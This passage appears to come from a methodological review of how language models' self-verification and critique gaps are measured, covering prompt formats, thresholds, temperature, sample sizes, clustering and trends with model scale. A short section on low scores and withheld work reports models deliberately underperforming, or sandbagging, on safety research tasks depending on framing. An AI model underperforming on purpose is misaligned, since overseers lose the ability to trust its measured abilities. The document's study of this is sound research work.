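Even with perfect labels, the measured gap depends on how the researcher asks for the verdict. Song and colleagues had 21 models judge their own answers to grade-school maths problems in several ways. Keeping the answers a model rated best by multiple choice raised accuracy by 7.42 percentage points for Qwen-1.5 7B but lowered it by 5.61 points for the larger Qwen-1.5 14B. When the models instead wrote a short justification and a score out of ten, the gains were 1.84 and 1.69 points. The larger model therefore appears unable to judge its own work when tested by multiple choice, but about as good at it as the smaller model when tested by reasoned scores.

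### Four ways to ask for a verdict

Song and colleagues used four methods:

- **Multiple choice.** The model reads a solution and writes nothing. The researchers look at the probabilities it gives to "Correct" and "Incorrect" as the next word, and divide the first by the sum of the two.
- **Reasoned verdict.** The model writes a justification of up to 50 words and then a verdict of correct or incorrect.
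- **Reasoned score.** The model writes the same kind of justification and then a score from 1 to 10.
- **Tournament.** The model compares two solutions at a time, and the better one goes through. After five rounds, one answer in 32 is left.

Multiple choice and reasoned scores also need a threshold. The threshold can be the same number for all questions, or it can vary by question to keep a set share of the answers, such as the best-rated fifth.

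| Method and threshold | Gap for Qwen-1.5 7B | Gap for Qwen-1.5 14B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, best 30% per question | 7.18 | −2.04 | −9.22 |
| Multiple choice, best 20% per question | 7.42 | −5.61 | −13.03 |
| Multiple choice, fixed at 0.7 | 3.68 | 2.36 | −1.32 |
| Multiple choice, fixed at 0.8 | 6.13 | −1.06 | −7.19 |
| Reasoned verdict | 4.07 | 1.79 | −2.28 |
| Reasoned score of at least 8 | 1.84 | 1.69 | −0.15 |
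| Reasoned score of at least 9 | 0.70 | 2.00 | +1.30 |
| Tournament, five rounds | 3.59 | 3.16 | −0.43 |

A study that used only one of these rows could report a collapse, no change or an improvement.

Keeping the best-rated answers to each question lowers accuracy only if those answers are wrong more often than the rest. For the 14B model, keeping fewer of them lowered accuracy further, which fits this explanation. Yet a fixed threshold of 0.7 raised its accuracy. Perhaps both its lowest and its very highest probabilities marked wrong answers. The model improved its answers with every method in which it wrote a justification first, so the negative gaps understate how well it could detect wrong answers.

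Reasoned verdicts and scores also gave positive gaps for all the medium-sized and large models, while multiple choice sometimes did not. But the prompts differed in more than the form of the verdict. For a reasoned verdict, the model had to treat a solution as incorrect if it lacked the phrase "The answer is". For a reasoned score, it had to give a 1 if a longer phrase was missing. The multiple-choice prompt had no such rule. To test the form of the verdict alone, a researcher would have to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

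Another weakness of multiple-choice scores is that the ratio doesn't show how likely the model was to write either word. Probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1% give a score of 0.67, as do 60% and 30%, but in the first case the model would almost certainly have written something else. Saunders and colleagues calculated their discriminator's scores from the same kind of ratio, but had trained their models to answer yes or no at that point. Song and colleagues used base models, which had no such training, and relied on four examples in the prompt.

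### Where to set the threshold

Moving the threshold can change the gap even if the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same. The next table uses the signal detection model from earlier, with a sensitivity *d*′ of 1 and a generator that is right 60% of the time.

| Illustration, *d*′ = 1, *p* = 0.6 | Lenient | Neutral | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate *t* | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
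| False positive rate *f* | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Discriminating skill *J* | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Share of answers accepted | 84% | 54% | 21% |
| Filtering gap | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The filtering gap quadruples from left to right because the verifier becomes more selective. If larger models tend to give higher scores, a fixed threshold becomes more lenient as models grow, so the gap can shrink even if sensitivity stays the same.

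Keeping a set share of the answers avoids this problem, since it makes every model equally selective. For Llama-3.1 8B, keeping the best-rated fifth raised accuracy by 4.57 points, while a fixed threshold of 0.7 lowered it by 2.25. The model could rank its answers, but its probabilities did not suit that threshold. However, keeping a set share means accepting a fifth of the answers even when all of them are wrong. It also works poorly when many answers have the same score, as with reasoned scores, where the most common score was 10.

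A gap measured with a fixed threshold can change sharply when the threshold changes slightly. Qwen-2 0.5B had a gap of +3.81 points at a threshold of 0.7 and −6.59 at 0.8. One possible cause is how researchers count questions on which no answer reaches the threshold. If these make up 10% of questions and the generator is right on them half the time, counting them as failures lowers the gap by 5 points. Counting them at the generator's unfiltered accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues did, leaves the gap unchanged.

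Tuning the threshold on the test questions also inflates the measured gap. Suppose a verifier has no skill, and a researcher tries eight thresholds, each giving a gap estimate with an independent standard error of one point. The best of the eight will show a gap of about +1.4 points on average. For comparison, many of the gaps in Song and colleagues' results are only about 2 points.

Song and colleagues report results at the thresholds that worked best and do not describe using a separate set of questions to choose them. The resulting bias is probably small. Neighbouring thresholds accept many of the same answers, so trying several does not amount to several independent attempts, and most models shared the same best threshold. Choosing a different threshold for each model would have risked much more bias.

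They also suggested finding the threshold on a small model and applying it to a large one, which saves compute. In a study of scale, however, this favours the small model, because the threshold is chosen to suit only that model. It is better to set aside some labelled questions and use them to choose each model's threshold in the same way. Song and colleagues point out that such a set can help even when a verifier tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones, since the researcher can use the labels to learn how to weight the scores.

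### When methods disagree

Different methods' scores for the same answers were generally weakly correlated. Correlations were usually highest between methods of the same type, such as two that used written reasoning. The methods also improved accuracy in different ways. For Qwen-1.5 7B, reasoned judgements slightly improved accuracy on most questions, while multiple choice pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%.

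Low correlations between methods could mean that the methods draw on different knowledge, but random variation in the verdicts also lowers them. Song and colleagues sampled only one verdict per answer. In a separate check, they sampled 64 reasoned verdicts on each answer and found that larger models nearly always repeated the same verdict, while smaller models were less consistent. Some of the disagreement between methods in small models may therefore be due to chance, and a single verdict may be a worse guide to a small model's ability than to a large model's.

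Combining judging methods gives better evidence that they draw on different knowledge. When Qwen-2 1.5B kept only answers that passed both the multiple-choice and the reasoned-score filters, the gap was 7.68 points, compared with 5.27 for multiple choice alone and 2.78 for reasoned scores alone. A stricter filter can raise a gap by itself, but that is unlikely to explain the gain here, because tightening the multiple-choice filter from the best 30% to the best 20% lowered this model's gap from 6.09 to 5.27. A gap measured with one prompt is therefore better read as a lower limit on what the model can detect.

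A combined filter can also have the faults of the filters it includes. For Qwen-1.5 14B, requiring answers to pass both reasoned filters gave a gap of +2.45 points, but requiring them to pass the multiple-choice filter as well gave a gap of −5.60.

### Missing verdicts and misread answers

Small models fail to give a verdict in the required form more often than large ones do. Lu and colleagues discarded outputs without a boxed answer, while Zhou and colleagues counted an invalid verdict as half an acceptance. Suppose a small verifier gives a valid verdict 70% of the time, with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4 when it does.

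| Illustration: how the researcher counts an invalid verdict | *t* | *f* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Counts it as half an acceptance | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Counts it as a wrong verdict | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

If a large verifier has the same *t* and *f* but always gives a valid verdict, its *J* is 0.40 under every rule. The two models appear equally skilled under the first rule, but the larger one appears more skilled under the others. Leaving out invalid verdicts is a fair way to measure what a model can judge if the failures are random, but they often aren't, because a model is more likely to run out of space on a hard problem. Counting invalid verdicts is a fair way to measure how useful the verifier would be in practice. A report should give the share of invalid outputs for each model and role so that readers can apply either rule.

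The generator's formatting can also create a gap. Suppose a small model is right half the time but leaves out the required closing phrase in 20% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. An automatic scorer that needs the phrase puts its accuracy at 40%. Filtering the answers with a verifier that checks only for the phrase raises this to 50%. A large model that always includes the phrase would gain nothing from the same verifier, so the gap would appear to close with scale.

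Song and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained models on their own filtered answers. After one round, Qwen-1.5 7B and 14B scored higher than the filtered answers they had trained on. The researchers attributed this to formatting. Before training, a scorer that accepted only the required format gave lower scores than a more flexible one. After training, their scores agreed.

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts may therefore come from the scoring. A new prompt can change how a model writes its answer without changing the answer. Researchers can test this by rescoring the same outputs with a more flexible method. If the differences between prompts mostly disappear, the prompts were affecting the format. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem in advance by checking maths answers with several matching programs, and then with two language models that compared each answer with the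 known one. The reversal for Qwen-1.5 14B is harder to attribute to misread verdicts, because multiple-choice scores come directly from probabilities.

### How far other prompts have been a test

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with two other verification prompts. One was a short instruction to grade the solution step by step. The other required the verifier to solve the problem itself before judging the answer. With both prompts, the verifier still accepted more correct answers on easier problems and detected fewer errors made by stronger generators.

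This makes it less likely that those two patterns come from the wording of one prompt. But the check used only one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, and only maths problems, so it does not show whether other prompts would change the trend across verifiers of different ability. All three prompts also let the verifier reason before its verdict, so the check did not cover the method without written reasoning that produced the large reversal in Song and colleagues' results. The instruction to solve the problem first may also have made little difference, since verifiers often did so without being told to.

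### Temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a low temperature, the answers to a question resemble each other, so a judge has less to choose from. Suppose answers to one question are right 70% of the time at a high temperature and 95% of the time at a low one. A perfect judge choosing between two answers raises accuracy by 21 percentage points at the high temperature and by about 5 at the low one.

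Song and colleagues normally used a temperature of 0.7 and repeated their test of the Qwen-1.5 family at 0.5 and 1. The relative gap rose with training compute at both added temperatures, except for the 14B model at temperature 1, an exception they attributed to noise. Gains were smaller at 0.5, probably because the answers were less varied. Because they changed the temperature for answers and verdicts together, the two effects cannot be separated.

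For their synthetic tasks, Saunders and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 and critiques at temperature 0. Other settings they had tried first gave qualitatively similar results, but with win rates closer to 50% and larger error bars. Choosing settings that make a gap easier to see is a reasonable way to test whether the gap exists, but it makes the gap's size less meaningful, because a different temperature would have given a smaller one.

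The comparison with a single answer also depends on temperature. Saunders and colleagues found that sampling at temperature 0 improved accuracy on these tasks, so G at temperature 1 was below what the models could achieve. Suppose accuracy is 0.60 at temperature 1, and a judge with a *J* of 0.5 raises it to 0.72. If accuracy at temperature 0 is 0.70, the judge's advantage over the best single answer is 0.02, not 0.12. Reporting the model's best single-answer accuracy next to G would make this visible. The discriminators were also trained on answers sampled at temperature 0, so the test answers probably contained more slips than the training answers.

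### Prompting and training

Fine-tuning often brings out more of what a model can do than prompting does. Saunders and colleagues compared their best critic with a model trained from the same pre-trained model to follow general instructions. The general model wrote surprisingly helpful critiques, with or without examples in the prompt. The trained critic wrote helpful critiques more often, but still less often than humans did. A CD gap measured with prompts alone could therefore partly reflect a lack of training in writing critiques.

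Training one role more than another can itself create a difference between them. The 2022 training data for topic-based summaries contained 31,279 examples of judging whether an answer had a flaw and 15,277 critiques, while the synthetic tasks had 100,000 and 50,000. The discriminator thus had about twice as many examples as the critic, which could have widened the CD gap. However, counting examples is a crude comparison because a critique contains far more information than a yes or no. Retraining with different amounts of each kind would show whether the gap was still changing at the original amounts.

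Instruction training can also obscure a scaling trend. When Song and colleagues repeated their scaling test on instruction-trained models, the relative gap no longer rose steadily with scale in the Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 families. It still rose steadily in Llama-2, but they tested only three models in that family. The results of a scale study that mixes base and instruction-trained models may therefore reflect differences in training as much as differences in size.

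### When generating includes judging

Reasoning models may check their work as they write, which makes it harder to separate generating from judging. Lu and colleagues found far more signs of such checking in solutions by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models than in those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

A solution counted as checking its work if it contained any of 17 words and phrases, including "wait" and "mistake". A solution to a problem about waiting for a train might therefore match without any checking. Longer solutions also have more chances to match, but length is unlikely to explain the difference between the models. Only 1% to 2% of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 solutions matched. If all of those matches were chance, solutions 20 times as long would match 18% to 33% of the time, far less often than the Qwen3 and DeepSeek solutions did. Qwen3 and DeepSeek probably do check more, although a match does not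 show that the check was thorough or found anything.

It is less certain that self-checking explains why these models gain little from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained further for reasoning, and found that this training reduced the gain from self-judging in both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But the trained Qwen2.5 models almost never used the checking phrases, so something else must have reduced their gain. The training also made them better at solving problems, which would leave fewer errors for self-judging to remove.

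If self-checking does matter, the same model can have different GD gaps with reasoning on and off. Suppose that with reasoning off, its first drafts are right 60% of the time, and a judge with a *J* of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points. With reasoning on, the model corrects some drafts itself and reaches 75%. The remaining errors are hard for it to spot, so *J* falls to 0.1 and the judge adds only about 2 points. The gap nearly vanishes even though final accuracy rises from 72% to about 77%. A report should therefore give the final accuracy as well as the gap and, where possible, test the model with reasoning on and off.

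Judging can include generating, since a verifier may solve the problem to check an answer. Output length gives some indication of how much generating a check involves. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o used an average of 482 tokens to solve a problem and 193 to check an answer by the smaller Qwen3-4B. These checks were usually too short to repeat a full solution, though they could contain a brief one. Reasoning models may write much longer checks, so a study should report the average output length for each role.

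### Low scores and withheld work

A model may also do less than it can, so a low score need not mean low ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that a task's framing changed how much of the work a model completed. GPT 5.4 nano's refusals to answer factual questions, described earlier, are a more visible example. If a prompt's framing reduces the quality of critiques but not of verdicts, the CD gap will grow for reasons unrelated to what the model can put into words.

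### Equal effort for each role

Researchers can reduce these problems by writing several prompts for each role and putting the same effort into each role. Suppose scores vary across prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of five prompts will score about 2.3 points higher than a single prompt. A team that keeps the best of five prompts for the discriminator but tries only one for the critic would therefore add about 2.3 points to the CD gap. Testing on new questions does not remove this advantage, because the chosen prompt really is better, so the team would need to try as many prompts for the critic.

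Prompts that a team develops on its largest model may suit that model best, so the team should give each model size the same number of prompts, labelled examples and training runs. It should choose among them using questions that are not in the final test.

The report should then give the result for every prompt, not only the best one. The best prompt's result is closer to what the model can do, while the range across prompts shows how much a conclusion depends on the wording. In Song and colleagues' results, the gap fell from Qwen-1.5 7B to 14B in seven of the eight settings in the table above, and rose from 14B to 72B in seven of the eight. The direction of each change is fairly consistent, but the size of the rise ranges from 0.78 to 10.36 points. Four of the settings use the same multiple-choice probabilities, and two use the same reasoned scores, so seven out of eight is weaker evidence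 than seven separate tests would be.

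## Small samples of questions, of errors and of models

A change in a gap is harder to measure than either of the abilities behind it, because the random errors of four estimates add up. To claim that the CD gap shrank between a small model and a large one, a researcher has to estimate D and C for both models. The change is D − C for the large model minus D − C for the small one.

### How many comparisons a change needs

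Suppose all four estimates are win rates near 0.6, each from *n* independent comparisons. A comparison that ends in a win or a loss has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the variance of the change is 4 × 0.24/*n* = 0.96/*n*. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a true change δ in 80% of studies if δ is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The number of comparisons needed for each estimate is therefore

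*n* = 2.80² × 0.96/δ².

| Illustration: win rates near 0.6, difference of 0.02 | Comparisons per condition |
|---|---|
| One win rate against a fixed value | 4,700 |
| D − C for one model | 9,400 |
| Change in D − C between two models | 18,800 |
| The same change, if D and C have a correlation of 0.5 | 9,400 |

Detecting a change of 0.02 thus takes about 19,000 comparisons per condition, or 75,000 in all. Saunders and colleagues' test set for summaries had 770 questions. With one comparison per question in each condition, they could reliably have detected a change no smaller than about 0.10, or 0.07 with a correlation of 0.5. Counting ties as half a win lowers the variance, so the real figures may be somewhat lower.

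Selecting from more than two answers can widen the gap and so make it easier to detect. If each answer has probability *p* = 0.6 of being correct, a perfect judge gains 0.24 at N = 2 and 0.40 at N = 8. An imperfect judge's gain may not keep growing with N. When Saunders and colleagues selected summaries by their critiques, the best of four was consistently better than the best of two, but the best of eight was possibly worse than the best of four.

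### Pairing the estimates

The correlation between D and C arises because the discriminator and the critic choose between the same two answers. When both answers are right or both are wrong, D − C is zero. Suppose *p* is 0.6 on every question and, in pairs with one right answer, the discriminator picks it 75% of the time and the critic 70%, independently. Their results then have a correlation of 0.54, which cuts the variance of D − C by about half.

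Human ratings can reduce this advantage. If the discriminator and the critic keep the same answer and two labelers rate it separately, the ratings may differ by chance. It is better to rate the answer once and use that rating for both.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question and taking the standard error of those differences. The same method works for a change in a gap. For each question, the researcher subtracts the small model's D − C from the large model's. The standard error of the results accounts for every correlation among the four scores.

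Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models answering the same questions. On most tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's score. Unrelated scores would give twice that variance, so this implies a correlation of about 0.5. A gap study compares ways of selecting an answer rather than models, so it should estimate its own correlation in a pilot. Pairing across model sizes may help little, because the questions that a small model gets sometimes right and sometimes wrong are often different from those for a large model.

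### More answers to the same questions

Part of the noise comes from which questions are in the test, and part from which answers the model happens to give. Drawing more answers per question reduces only the second part. For the difference between models A and B, Miller gives

*n* = 2.80² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B)/δ²,

where *n* is the number of questions, ω² is the variance of the true difference across questions, σ² is a model's average variance over repeated answers to one question, and *K* is the number of answers per question. In his example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (His ω² of 1/9 should be 1/12 under the assumptions he states, which gives 12.9 and 6.8 points.)

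Wang found that the noise from answers is usually larger than the noise from questions, so averaging over several answers to each question often helps a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. A paired test lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

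Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging several answers per question. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model is always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest. This removes the random variation between answers to the same question, but it triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which sampling more answers can't reduce.

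Extra answers to the same question also don't count as extra questions. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each of 1,320 grade-school maths problems, almost 169,000 in all. If the probability of a right answer were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, treating all these answers as independent would give average accuracy a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, when the correct figure would be 0.80.

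They took only one verdict per answer, but this probably adds little noise. The larger models nearly always repeated their verdicts. The smaller models were less consistent, but averaging 128 verdicts per question removes much of that variation.

The number of questions is therefore the tighter limit, and the tables of gaps give no standard errors. If the gap varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), a change between two models would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so changes of up to 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. Standard errors would also have shown whether noise could explain the 14B model's departure from the rising trend at temperature 1.

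### Questions that belong together

Labelers in the 2022 study wrote between one and eight questions about each passage. If a passage is confusing, a model may do badly on all its questions, so they provide less information than the same number about different passages. With *m* questions per passage and a correlation ρ between scores on the same passage, the variance is multiplied by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For three questions per passage and an invented ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.4, and 770 questions provide as much information as 550 independent ones.

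The effect of clustering varies greatly between tests. When Miller accounted for it in real results, the standard error grew by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but by only 1.10 on a part of RACE with about three. Clustering should usually matter less for a gap than for accuracy, because a confusing passage lowers both D and C. It still matters if the flaws in some passages are unusually hard to put into words.

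The standard remedy is to *bootstrap* by passage. The researcher randomly draws, with replacement, as many passages as the original set contains, keeping all the questions, answers, verdicts and critiques that belong to each. They recalculate the gap, repeat both steps thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This preserves both the pairing and the clusters. Saunders and colleagues did this for some of their results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases.

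A bootstrap fails when there are few clusters to draw from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on maths problems generated from templates, where a template is one problem with changeable names and numbers. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. In the ten-template case, 95% intervals from resampling templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. On software tasks drawn from two code repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time.

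Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier models' results, then widen the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for single answers, but coverage fell as low as 76% for the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right. That chance is the accuracy of a perfect judge in best-of-16, so the correction needs checking before it is used for selection gaps.

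Prompts and model graders form clusters too, since every score in a study may depend on one wording and one grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignore these choices were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. More data made the confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around a value specific to one setup. Using several prompts and graders, rather than more questions, can fix this.

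### When the errors run out

A study of error detection can have many questions and still have very few errors. A model that answers 98% of 500 questions correctly makes only ten errors. If a verifier detects seven of them, its measured detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 89%. If the next model answers 99% correctly and the verifier detects three of its five errors, the interval is 23% to 88%. These results are compatible with a large rise, a large fall or no change in the detection rate. Some of the ten apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key.

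| Generator accuracy | Errors in 500 questions | Questions needed to estimate a 70% detection rate to within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 162 |
| 90% | 50 | 810 |
| 98% | 10 | 4,050 |
| 99.5% | 2 or 3 | 16,200 |

Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% between two models takes about 350 errors from each. A model with 98% accuracy has to answer more than 17,000 questions to make that many errors.

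When there are few wrong answers, the estimate of *J* is imprecise no matter how many right answers there are. The variance of *J* is *t*(1 − *t*)/*n*_right + *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*_wrong, where *n*_right and *n*_wrong are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With *t* = 0.9 on 490 right answers and *f* = 0.3 on ten wrong ones, the standard error is 0.15, and nearly all of it comes from the ten wrong answers. Drawing 128 answers per question would produce far more wrong answers, but they might still come from only a few dozen questions. Using harder questions would help more. Researchers can also pool errors from several test sets, provided they use the same sets for every model.

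The intervals above use Wilson's method, which remains reliable in small samples. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 42% to 98% for seven out of ten. For ten out of ten it gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's runs from 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, but Wilson's intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well.

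For clustered or paired data, only Bayesian methods that modelled that structure reached the right coverage in small samples. The simulations favoured these methods somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that they assumed. In tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were generally still no worse than the usual ones.

Bowyer and colleagues also describe a method for measures that are not simple averages, such as *J* and verifier gain. The researcher counts right answers accepted, right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and adds one to each count. The researcher then draws thousands of sets of four proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with the four resulting numbers as its parameters, calculates the measure for each set, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the verifier above,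 with a measured *J* of 0.60, the interval is about 0.29 to 0.79. The method assumes independent answers, so it does not replace a bootstrap by passage when there are many passages.

### Reading the error bars of 2022

The error bars in the 2022 paper extend one standard error on each side, so they cover the true value about 68% of the time. A 95% interval would be about twice as long. If two independent estimates have equally long bars that just fail to overlap, the estimates differ by only about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time if the true values were equal.

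In the experiment with planted flaws, Saunders and colleagues report that labelers found more valid critiques per summary with a critic's help (0.96 ± 0.09) than without it (0.62 ± 0.07). They also found more critiques that were both valid and novel (0.24 ± 0.06 against 0.18 ± 0.05). The first difference is about three standard errors, but the second is less than one, so the data do not show an increase in critiques that were both valid and novel.

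A flat line with wide error bars is weak evidence that a gap is constant. To show that a gap has not changed, a researcher needs an interval narrow enough to exclude every change that would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses limits fixed in advance. If the limits are ±0.02 and the gap does not change, a study needs about 20,500 independent comparisons per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that any change falls within them, slightly more than it would need to detect a change of 0.02.

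### Models are a sample too

Asking each model more questions measures its gap more precisely, but a plot of the gap against model scale still has only one point per model. With five models, as in the 2022 study, a correlation between gap and scale must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Number of models | Correlation needed | Chance that unrelated gaps rise or fall in perfect order |
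|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1 in 12 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1 in 60 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1 in 2,520 |
| 21 | 0.43 | negligible |

A correlation of 0.8 between model size and gap across five models has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. With enough questions, a researcher can establish that the five models' gaps differ, but not whether size explains the difference, since the models may also differ in training data and methods.

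Models from the same family are not independent, because they share data and training methods. The 21 models that Song and colleagues tested come from six families. If the correlation within a family were 0.5 and the families were equally large, the design effect would be 1 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, and the 21 models would provide as much information as about nine independent ones. Checkpoints from a single training run add even less independent information.

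Comparing models only within their own family removes the effect of whatever the family has in common. The researcher fits a slope to each family and treats each slope as one data point. If positive and negative slopes were equally likely, all six families would have positive slopes by chance one time in 64. But Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are closely related, so six may overstate the number of independent cases.

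*The Future of Facts* tests two sizes of model from each of four families. Even if size had no effect, the four families would all show a difference in the same direction one time in eight by chance. The experiment uses 25 invented facts in each of six categories, so at 50% accuracy, a model's score on one category has a standard error of ten percentage points. All eight models learned the same 150 facts, so adding models would not average out anything peculiar about those facts.

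### A gap plotted against its own baseline

Researchers sometimes plot a gap against the generator's accuracy, G, instead of model size. If the measured G is too high by chance, the point moves right and the gap D − G shrinks; the reverse happens if G is too low. The plot therefore slopes downward even if the true gap is the same for every model.

In an extreme case, all the models have a true G of 0.60 and a true D of 0.70, measured independently and equally precisely. The expected correlation between the measured gap and the measured G is then about −0.71. More generally, if the true accuracies have a variance of τ² across models and the measurement error has a variance of σ², a constant gap produces a slope of

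−σ²/(τ² + σ²).

With a measurement error of 0.02, the slope is −0.31 if the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.03, but only −0.01 if the standard deviation is 0.20. The false slope is therefore a problem mainly when the models have similar accuracies or the test has few questions. It resembles the regression to the mean that appears when researchers sort questions by difficulty using the same answers they score.

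The most direct remedy is to put something other than accuracy on the horizontal axis. Saunders and colleagues used loss and Song and colleagues used training compute, so their main plots avoid this problem. If accuracy must go on the axis, it should be measured on separate questions.

Another solution is to calculate G from the same answers that the judge selects from. Suppose an unskilled judge keeps *k* of *n* answers. Luck in the full set carries over to the kept answers, and the covariance between their average and the full average is σ₁²/*n*, where σ₁² is the variance of a single answer. This equals the variance of the full average, so the gap has no correlation with G. Song and colleagues filtered the same 128 answers they used to calculate accuracy, which prevents this kind of false slope but does not remove the real effect of ceilings and floors.

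Gaps calculated from the same estimate also share its error. If the estimate of G is too low by chance, the GD and GC gaps both look too large, so a rise in both is not two separate pieces of evidence. The CD gap rises with any chance error in D, so a plot of the CD gap against D slopes upward.

### Many measures and one trend

A researcher who tries enough measures will probably find a trend in one of them. Saunders and colleagues had three measures of summary quality and five versions of C, which allow 15 CD gaps. If the gaps were independent and none had a real trend, at least one would show a significant trend at the 5% level in 54% of studies. The gaps are related, so the true figure is lower, but it is hard to calculate.

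Choosing between experiments has a similar effect. Saunders and colleagues first tried to show that critiques help people compare two answers, using the combined judgement of five people as the ground truth. Human-written critiques helped significantly, but model-written ones gave only small improvements, within the noise, and the researchers stopped because the experiment needed too much labelling. They then measured how many flaws labellers found, a task they expected to show the effect more easily. They reported both attempts, so readers can take the weaker result into account.

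The simplest protection is to name one main measure before seeing the results and report all the others as exploratory. If several must count equally, the researcher can divide the significance level by their number. With 15 measures, the correlation needed for significance with five models rises from 0.88 to 0.98. A permutation test is less strict when the measures are related. It reassigns the gaps to the model sizes in all 120 orders, finds the strongest trend on any measure each time, and compares the real result with those trends. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, provides corrections for multiple tests and paired and clustered comparisons.

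*A Calibrated Instrument* also includes a null test comparing two samples from the same model. When this test is applied to gaps, the whole analysis should find a change between the two samples in about 5% of repetitions. A higher rate points to a mistake, such as ignoring clusters or choosing a measure after seeing the results. A positive control tests whether the analysis misses a known change. For example, flipping a random 10% of a discriminator's verdicts lowers its *J* by a fifth on average. If the analysis cannot detect that drop, it could not have detected a real drop of the same size either.

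## Which reported trends with model scale survive

Published studies report about a dozen trends in these abilities and gaps as models grow, and the pitfalls above weaken the evidence for some more than others. A trend *survives* here if no known confound could plausibly have produced it. It *survives in part* if its direction holds but its size or interpretation depends on the choice of measure or comparison. It is *undecided* if the data fit a rise about as well as a fall.

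### What counts as a larger model

Saunders and colleagues measured scale by fine-tuning loss. This loss is a reasonable substitute for model size, since it correlated strongly with parameter count among the models they could compare directly. However, if the loss covers critiques as well as answers and verdicts, a model counts as larger partly because it predicts human critiques better, so some of the improvement in critiques with scale results from how scale was measured.

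Song and colleagues measured scale by pre-training compute, which leaves out all later training. Lu and colleagues found that post-training for reasoning raised average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 models and by 35.4% for Qwen3 models. A Qwen3 model would have the same pre-training compute before and after that post-training, so its position on the compute axis of a plot would not change.

Zhou and colleagues ordered models by the share of problems they solve. Qwen3-32B ranks above Qwen2.5-72B on hard maths problems, despite having fewer than half the parameters. A trend in this ordering shows whether better solvers are better judges, but larger models may not follow the same trend.

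*The Future of Facts* compares large, medium and small versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. It treats the smaller versions as distilled, meaning trained on a larger model's outputs. Size and training method therefore change together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Self-critique improves on summaries

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models criticised their own summaries better, whether or not the count included summaries without a recorded flaw. The training data could have contributed, because most of the critiques in it concerned answers by relatively capable models. Every critic was therefore trained on errors more like the largest model's than the smallest's, which could have given larger models an advantage in self-critique. Saunders and colleagues believed this effect was minimal, and their comparison of different pairings of critic and generator supports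 them. Larger critics did better even on summaries from the same generator, for which all critics had the same training. The training data should also have made larger models' summaries easier to criticise, but they were harder.

Results on revision are similar. When larger models revised their summaries, with or without a critique, the revisions were clearly better than the originals, while small models gained little or nothing. In this test, a model could keep its original summary if its own discriminator preferred it, which protected poor revisers. When the researchers removed that option, small models did exceptionally badly at revising from a critique, so the option had made the difference between small and large models look smaller.

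The trend survives for summaries only in models trained to imitate people. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would persist if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Such training could make answers convincing faster than it improves critiques.

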